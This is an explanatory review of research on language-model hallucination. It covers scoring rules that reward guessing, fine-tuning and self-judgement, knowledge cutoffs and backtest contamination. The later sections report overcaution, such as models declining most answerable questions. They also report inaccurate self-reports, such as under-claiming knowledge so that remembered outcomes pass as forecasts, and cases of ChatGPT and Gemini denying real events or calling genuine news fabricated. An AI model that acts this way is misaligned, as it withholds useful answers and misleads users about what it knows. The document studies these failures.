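| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
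| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so the model had mostly been right to decline.

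### How far scoring explains the guessing

Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. The *Nature* paper tested a simple check on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined. The wrong-answer figures in the next table are calculated from the published scores.

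| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty they tried, though at a penalty of zero they used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

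This evidence shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. None of these experiments trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared the results. OpenAI states that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It also released GPT-5-mini, which declines far more often than o4-mini, even though declining lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so the pressure from accuracy scores can't be overwhelming.

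The argument also applies less directly to invented names. No answer about Wenderhalm's birthplace is right, so under ordinary scoring a guess gains nothing over "I don't know". Models would have to learn to guess on real questions and carry the habit over to invented ones. This seems likely because the questions look alike, but it doesn't follow from the scoring argument.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the practical objection that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. They also acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and declined leave no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess Graz".

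Stating a penalty also doesn't help if the model ignores it. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. Instructing them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models decline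 more often.

Moon also told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model that often declines to answer can therefore be reacting to the wording of an instruction without weighing confidence against risk. The same may be true of the open models in SyntHal that stopped inventing answers once a prompt told them to admit ignorance.

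### What fine-tuning teaches

Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the replies its fine-tuning examples gave to such questions. It learns to state facts without knowing them if those examples stated facts it had never learned, and to admit ignorance if the examples did. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, when Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on new information, hallucination rates could fall at first and then rise.

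Fu and colleagues found that learning new facts usually made models worse at judging which questions they could answer. Some models began to underestimate what they could answer, while the larger Qwen models tended to overestimate it more.

Their main experiment showed a further drawback. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 trivia questions in the ordinary way and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4% on the training questions but fell from 67.2% to 54.6% on the new ones. The AUROC of the model's judgement on the new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, though three further runs with different settings averaged 0.627.

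Fu and colleagues propose a remedy that trains knowledge and judgement separately:

1. The model writes its own answers to the new questions. Where one is wrong, the team replaces only the wrong words and trains the model on the answer itself, leaving the rest of its reply alone. They save copies of the model as it learns.
2. They train a separate set of added weights to predict, for each saved copy, whether that copy can answer a given question. The judgement thus learns to follow the model's knowledge as it changes.
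3. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, then trains the model to reason briefly, state whether it can answer, and either answer or explain why it can't.

The next table gives the results on the 1,000 questions the model had not studied. Over-claiming is the share of the questions it got wrong that it had judged it could answer, and under-claiming is the share of the questions it got right that it had judged it could not.

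| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC of judgement | Over-claiming | Under-claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After step 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After step 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After step 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Most of the improvement in judgement comes from the second step. The model still over-claims on more than two fifths of the questions it gets wrong, and the rewards in the third step may be part of the reason. A correct answer to a question the model can answer earns 2 points, and a wrong answer to one it can't answer costs 2. Declining costs 1 point if the model could have answered and earns 0.5 if it couldn't and explains why. If *p* is the probability that the model can answer, answering pays better when

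2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > −*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 0.45. The rewards therefore favour answering even when the model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The model's judgement of its own answers also needs regular retraining. When the team taught the model three batches of facts in turn, the AUROC of a judgement trained only after the first batch fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of a judgement retrained after each batch stayed near 0.80. If the model is taught nothing new, an existing method does as well as the whole procedure, with an AUROC of 0.810. Two older Llama 2 models never learned to judge their answers, even when the team trained them to do so.

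Misleading cues can still affect the trained judgement. The team collected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its average confidence that it could answer was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. In another test, adding false but related sentences before a question raised confidence from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly. A consistent mistake would also pass the check in the *Nature* paper, because both answers would agree.

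Training can teach a model to decline only when a request is worded in certain ways. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, the model answered more than 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model respond more sensibly to new ones, but asking for a short reply still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined. These results come from only one or a few training runs, and the same method worked somewhat better on a Qwen model.

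### Training models to reason

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct ones. If wrong answers and refusals both earn nothing, guessing never scores worse than declining. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), fits that explanation. On a large collection of questions that have no answer or lack necessary information, training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models in PhantomBench similarly explained many invented terms that they didn't accept as real.

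But reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. OpenAI suggested that they might use the extra reasoning to recognise questions they can't answer. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, o3, "tends to make more claims overall" than o1, and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. Whether a reasoning model guesses or declines probably depends more on how developers reward its reasoning in training than on the reasoning itself.

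One way to change those rewards is to give the model some credit for admitting ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this reward equals the threshold *t* of the penalty rule, so setting it too high teaches the model to decline questions it would probably get right. Moon cites work in which this kind of training produced a model that always abstained.

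### How current commercial models differ

The testing company Artificial Analysis compares commercial models on factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The denominator contains every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the penalty rule with *L* = 1, or *t* = 0.5.

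The two measures can disagree, as two imaginary models show:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 15 | 15 | 15/30 = 50% | 55 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20/80 = 25% | 0 |

Model B has half the hallucination rate of Model A, but it gives more wrong answers and far fewer right ones. B is therefore the worse model on these questions, however large the penalty for errors. A low hallucination rate means a model usually declines when it lacks the answer, but users also need to know how often it lacks the answer.

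Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis's November 2026 report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October 2026 report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate is also 4% at medium effort, so a model's rate can depend on its effort setting.

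The model with the best net score isn't among those with the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, with 79% right answers and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, out of the 21% it did not get right, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It makes relatively few errors because it has learned so much, but it still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, but its few weights can hardly store more than a fraction of what Fable 5.2 has learned.

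By the same formula, the rate on SimpleQA without the instruction to guess is 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. These rates cannot be compared with those from AA-Omniscience because the questions differ. The October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed.

None of these figures covers invented names, because every question in both tests has a real answer. A model could decline obscure questions about real companies and still explain a disease that a tester made up.

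Newer versions of a model don't always decline to answer more often than older ones. Anthropic's system card for its 5.1 models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

### The cost of declining too often

Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points. If a new version gives *x* more right answers and *y* more wrong ones, its score rises only if *x* is greater than *L* × *y*. Compared with GPT-5-mini, o4-mini gave 4.6 points more right answers on SimpleQA and 56.0 points more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.08 points. A user brainstorming for a pub quiz might accept that many extra wrong answers, but someone asking about a drug dose would not.

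The trade-off is often much less one-sided. With the agreement check, Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell by 10 points and its wrong answers by 19. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

Models that habitually decline lose far more correct answers. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When Moon forced it to answer those 483, it got 32% of them right, or about 155.

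Moon recovered some of these losses by having a separate program decide whether to give a model's answer. Moon used questions with known answers to adjust the model's estimates of how likely its answers were to be true, and the program gave an answer only if the adjusted estimate for that answer exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program gave 46% of answers across the 12 versions, and 71% of those it gave were right. The models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7% of questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The program scored higher for every version at that threshold. But when Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects, the program gave too many answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by declining everything. Developers who use such a filter would need new examples with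 known answers for each kind of question.

A model can also give part of an answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so "sometime in autumn" earns nothing when the question asks for a date. A model that knows only that Akratopoulos played at the 1896 Olympics would get no credit for saying so when asked for his birthplace, although a user would learn something true.

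## What models say about where their knowledge ends in time

A model needs some idea of when its knowledge ends to distinguish a match it knows too little about from one played after its training, such as the 2026 US Open final. The developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide, because a model's knowledge rarely stops all at once. The date the model gives can be wrong by years.

### Why a cutoff is not one date

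Training text contains relatively little about the latest events, because people keep writing about an event for years. If a developer stops collecting text in March, the text will include little more than news reports about a match played in February. For a match played three years earlier, it will also include player profiles, record books and retrospectives. A model's knowledge therefore tends to thin out before the cutoff.

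*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the mismatch to old pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that releases large collections of web pages and supplies much of the training text for many models. A collection from 2023 still contains many old pages, including 2016 versions of Wikipedia articles. Developers filter out duplicates, but the filters often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. RedPajama, an open training set, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the whole set are versions from before 2023.

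Later stages of training can move the date forward. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used grammar to find the year that a model treats as the present. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the probability of each verb that could come next. The implied current year is the first year for which

p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will).

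OLMo 2, an open model, trains first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated set. From the first stage to the second, the implied year moved from 2022 to 2024 in the version with 7 billion weights and from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in each stage's text moved in the same direction, so the new text probably caused the shift.

Post-training can add still newer information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may refer only to pretraining. Developers afterwards collect people's preferences between replies, and this data can contain a little information about later events.

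### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

A model's self-reported cutoff is the date it gives when asked when its training data ends. A model has no record of that date, so it can only give one it has learned. When van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts to get the current year from OLMo 2, the answers varied widely before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, every prompt produced 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

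Estimating a cutoff from what a model can do takes more work. Cheng and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* given the tokens before it)].

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The team took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the one whose Wikipedia text the model predicts best.

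The method worked well for three families of models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes Wikipedia as of March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for that month. The RedPajama model's perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, nearly four years before the date of the Wikipedia copy its developers included.

The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues gives a date for one source of text, which can be far from the end of the whole training set. Across 13 models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that this date missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average, compared with 0.85 years for their own grammar test. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues never intended their method to find the overall cutoff. Both methods need the probabilities a model gives to particular words, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

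Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, needed only the models' replies. They worked as follows:

1. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model extract roughly 8,400 questions from them.
2. By hand, they chose 1,713 questions about events that nobody could reliably have predicted, about seven for each week.
3. They told each model to answer concisely, not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know.
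4. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct answer.
5. An algorithm looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

The algorithm, called PELT, divides the scores into periods so as to minimise

Σ *C*(period) + β × (number of breaks),

where *C* measures how poorly a single average fits the scores in a period. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. It can find several breaks, which suits models whose knowledge ends in stages.

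| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported | Measured breaks | Declined after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
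| GPT-OSS 120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

The measured date is usually close to the stated one or somewhat earlier, while the self-reported date can be far too early. GPT-OSS 120B reported September 2021, which was two years before the measured date and almost three before the stated one. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it too cautious. It may also have learned the date from text about other models, since September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT.

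Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues think the first break could mark the end of its initial pretraining, with only selective updates afterwards. But 12 of the 35 models they list, from nine companies, have their first break in the same month, which would be unlikely if each break reflected a company's own training schedule. The companies may have used similar web text, or the questions may have become harder at that point.

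A model can also score low on events it knows about, because it may decline to answer questions about any date it has learned to treat as beyond its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than its stated cutoff, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit, but the change in its answer shows that what a model is told about its cutoff can strongly affect its reply.

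### Comparing knowledge with claims, fact by fact

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which individual facts a model thinks it knows, which a cutoff date doesn't show. Its test, FinDendro, is based on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy and stock market from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly values of 12 economic series, such as inflation and the oil price; 540 closing share prices of large companies; and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The test uses each value as first published, because checking against a later revision would make a correct memory look wrong.

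Every fact appears in four separate prompts, grouped into three tasks. For Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, which was $55.51, they work like this:

1. **Value.** The model chooses the price from four options. This task measures what it knows.
2. **Value and claim, in two wordings.** The same four prices each appear twice, making eight options. In the "recall" wording, one copy says "I know this value" and the other says "I do not know this value" and offers the price as a best guess. In the "predict" wording, the model has to predict the price, and the options say that it already knows the outcome or that it doesn't.
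3. **Dated prediction.** The "predict" prompt appears again, but it now begins by telling the model to assume that today is December 31, 2020, and to answer as it would on that date.

In the recall version, GPT-5 chose the option for not knowing the price and then guessed $55.51. In the dated version, it again said it did not know and predicted the same price. A person reading the second reply would think it was an impressively accurate forecast.

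One such answer proves little, since a random choice among four prices is right a quarter of the time. A model can also do well without remembering a month's value if it picks the option nearest to the previous month's. This strategy is right for 47% of the numerical facts, because many prices and rates hardly move in a month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured knowledge only on the 1,007 facts for which the strategy fails. For example, US inflation was 3.0% in June 2023, and the options were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. Inflation had been 4.0% in May, so a model using the strategy would choose 3.4% and be wrong.

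The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so a model could also score well by always choosing "unchanged". To prevent this, the team calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and no change, then averaged the three. With these controls, the score covers 1,340 facts, and random guessing scores about 27%.

| Model | Correct on value task | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
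|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The claims come from the recall wording, and the last two columns show how often the model was right about the same facts in the value task. GPT-5 claims to know far fewer of the facts than its accuracy suggests. The small Qwen models claim to know about 70% of them, although they do little better than chance.

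The 76% and 38% for GPT-5 cover different sets of facts, because Qian and colleagues counted claims over all 2,226 facts, including those the knowledge score leaves out. But the gap remains when both figures cover the same facts. GPT-5 claimed to know 54% of the 1,109 controlled facts inside its measured window of knowledge, while the published figures imply that it got roughly 86% of the 1,109 right. Among the facts in this group that it said it did not know, it got 75% right. It said it did not know any of the facts after the window, but got 33% of them right.

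Some of those 75% must be lucky guesses. Suppose that GPT-5 remembers a share *k* of the facts it disclaims inside the window and guesses the rest as well as it guesses later facts. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.33 = 0.75,

which gives a *k* of about 0.63. On this rough estimate, GPT-5 remembers something useful about nearly two thirds of the past outcomes that it says it doesn't know.

A model's claims about what it knows still predict its accuracy to some extent. Models might be more accurate on facts they claim to know only because those facts are older, so the team compared accuracy on facts from the same short period. GPT-5 was still 18 percentage points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on facts it said it didn't know. The difference was 39 points for GPT-4o and only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

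### When the claims outlast the knowledge

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ends and when its claims end. If *B* is a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and *C* is the chance level of 0.27, they set a threshold halfway between the two:

*T* = *C* + ½(*B* − *C*).

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above *T*. For a model that scored 0.67 in the earlier years, *T* would be 0.47. Its claims of knowledge end in the last quarter for which it claims to know facts at least about half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

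GPT-5's knowledge and its claims of knowledge both end in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ends in the second quarter of 2021, but its claims continue until the first quarter of 2023. That gap of seven quarters means it claims to know almost two years of facts that it mostly doesn't know. The gap stays at six or seven quarters when the threshold is one third of the way up from chance instead of halfway. GPT-4o's gap is less certain because the same change raises it from one quarter to six.

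LLMLagBench gives quite different dates for Llama 3.3 70B, with breaks in February and September 2023, most likely because the two tests cover different kinds of fact. Newspapers and websites repeat a major news story many times, but few people write about what an exchange rate averaged in a particular month. A model can easily name the winner of a 2022 election correctly but be unable to give the oil price for the month it was held. A measured cutoff therefore applies only to the kinds of fact tested.

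### What multiple choice leaves uncertain

The options in FinDendro are about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough memory is often enough to choose between them. A model that remembers only that Intel's shares cost around $55 that winter could pick $55.51 and truthfully say that it doesn't know the price. The results partly fit this explanation. GPT-5 picked the correct stock price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. All four large models' claims were much closer to their accuracy for the Federal Reserve's decisions, which have only three possible outcomes. Asking for the price without options would help separate exact memories from rough ones.

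The format also makes the model select a value even when it says it doesn't know, and allows only two levels of confidence, knowing and not knowing. In an ordinary conversation, GPT-5 might give no price, or say that it was fairly sure. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ if models made their claims in free text or as probabilities. Wording matters even within the test. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 54% in the value task but 44% in the "predict" task, where it had twice as many options.

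The study's controls rule out only the simplest way of being right without remembering, so a model that extends a trend correctly still gets credit. The team ran each prompt only once, and all the facts are about US finance. How often models under-claim in this way is a separate question from whether doing so is dishonest.

### Remembered outcomes that pass as forecasts

The difference between a rough memory and an exact one hardly matters to an investor, because either can spoil a backtest. A backtest applies a forecasting method to past dates and compares its forecasts with what happened. If the outcomes were in the model's training data, the test measures the model's memory as well as its ability to forecast, and the method may fail when used to predict the future.

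Researchers often try to prevent this by telling the model to answer as of an earlier date. In FinDendro, this instruction changed how often models claimed prior knowledge, but their accuracy hardly changed. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 63% to zero and accuracy stayed at 41%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 37% to 46%.

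For events inside its window of knowledge, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions, and 82% of those predictions were right. For events after the window, it got 39% right. A backtest on the earlier years alone would therefore make GPT-5 look more than twice as accurate as it was on outcomes it could not have read about.

Dropping the facts that a model claims to know doesn't solve the problem. For GPT-5, this would still leave 46% of the controlled facts that fall inside its window, and the model can answer three quarters of those. For Llama 3.3 70B, it would leave only 22%, though the model's accuracy on these is close to chance.

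Qian and colleagues recommend measuring a model's cutoff on relevant facts and testing the model only on later periods. This is safer than relying on the cutoff the model states, but their measure could still mislead. It puts the end of Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of financial figures in mid-2021, which would allow a trading test using 2022 data. But the model averaged 1.41 out of 2 on LLMLagBench's news questions up to February 2023. A model that knows about a war or a bankruptcy in 2022 has an advantage in predicting that year's share prices, even if it remembers none of them.

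A model trained only on text from before the test period would avoid the problem. Qian and colleagues tried several such models, and those of known size had at most about 1.5 billion weights. The models' accuracy was 25% to 30% both before and after their cutoffs, so they are too weak to show whether the approach works.

Forecasting tests on politics, science and sport have the same weakness, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways for answers to leak in:

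- **The prompt.** The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, when the model's own cutoff was November 2024.
- **Search results.** A web search restricted to pages from before 2020 for "jan 6" returned pages about US politics, an association that arose only from the Capitol riot in 2021.
- **The choice of questions.** Suppose that a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no.

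The last problem affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. They also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date instead, which is a firm limit because a model's weights rarely change after release.

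*OracleProto* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to 300 questions and 27 model configurations. For each question, models may use information up to and including a deadline, which is the day before the recorded outcome. The question counts only if the model's recorded date comes before that deadline. The latest recorded date was March 10, 2026, and the earliest deadline was March 11, so every configuration could attempt every question. A one-day margin is enough if the recorded dates are release dates, but risky if they are stated cutoffs. One answer still leaked, because a report on a race in Monaco was dated the day of the deadline.

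Other researchers are trying to help models set aside what they know. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tells a model that its memory ends on a certain day and that it must assume it never learned anything later. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models on critiques of answers that use later information. Its rules allow a model to mention a future event that was already scheduled, but not the result. A model answering as of January 2026 could say that a US Open final would take place in September but couldn't name the winner. FinDendro's results suggest that such methods should be judged by whether they lower a model's accuracy on past outcomes, since a model can stop claiming to know something and still use that knowledge.

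### Inventing recent events and denying them

When people ask about events after the cutoff, models make two opposite mistakes, one of which is to invent an answer. LLMLagBench told models not to speculate, but GPT-OSS 120B declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff and averaged 0.19 out of 2 on those questions. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the test, with 4 billion weights, declined 13% and averaged 0.14. Most of the answers the two models gave must therefore have been wrong.

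Training has a large effect here too. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. PLLuM 24B, a further-trained version of the same model, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and zero on 81% of them. Pęzik and colleagues attribute its occasional successes to guessing or marking errors. A model can sometimes guess the answer because the question narrows the options, as when it names the two players in a US Open semi-final.

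A model with no knowledge of an event also can't check what other people say about it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions, each with a passage supporting a false answer, and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 accepted the false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its cutoff and 92.0% of the time for events after it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 33.9% and 80.5%. The two groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Believing the only available source isn't unreasonable, but it makes search a less reliable way to make up for outdated knowledge.

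The opposite mistake is to deny that a real event took place. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and the magazine Wired asked several AI systems about it within hours. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research centre at Columbia University, quotes ChatGPT as replying "That didn't happen" and reports that it also denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT attributed the question to a mix-up with real events, according to the quotations in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the reports came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's system did not make the mistake.

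The cutoff of the ChatGPT version in the test was September 2024, so it couldn't have known about the capture from its training. But it also had no grounds for denying it. The absence of any record of an event changes the odds that it happened as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(no record if it happened) / *P*(no record if it did not).

If American forces had captured a president in 2019, a model's training data would almost certainly include reports of it, so a model with no record of the capture can reasonably deny that it happened. A model has no record of any event after its cutoff, so the missing record is no evidence that a later event didn't happen. Some doubt would have been fair, because the capture of a president is unlikely in any given week, but the honest reply was that the model's information ended in 2024.

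CJR points out that the cutoff doesn't fully explain the failure. When researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. The developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the system had probably failed to run a search the first time. Even without a search, the model could have avoided a flat denial.

Google's Gemini models have made a similar mistake about the current date. In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed 2025 dates to a faulty computer clock. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Karpathy could not convince the newer Gemini 3 that 2024 was over while it had no internet access. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, but it insisted they were fabricated. The model "kept inventing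 reasons why I must be trying to trick it", Karpathy wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date once it could search the web.

Sometimes the disbelief appears only in the model's reasoning. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. According to its summarised reasoning, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". *Gemini's hypothetical present* reports similar reasoning about 2026, but says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time on imagined scenarios.

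These cases are anecdotes, so they can't show how common the problem is. A plausible cause is that later dates appear mostly in forecasts, plans and fiction in text written before a model's cutoff. A model may have learned to treat any text with such a date as one of these. The grammar test suggests that stating the date might not be enough to correct this. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different current year in the prompt, models gave that year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%. It is unclear whether the same mechanism makes a model call real news fictional.

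To avoid both inventing and denying events, a model has to distinguish "I have no record of this" from "this is after my cutoff". *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training examples for this, set in an imagined world where the model's knowledge ends in December 2035. If a question names an invented event from 2030 to 2035, the preferred reply says there is no record of it. If the event is dated later, the preferred reply says it falls after the cutoff. The dispreferred reply answers with a made-up fact. The boundary is less clear in practice, because the training data may contain too little text about a real event from the last months before a cutoff for the model to learn about it.

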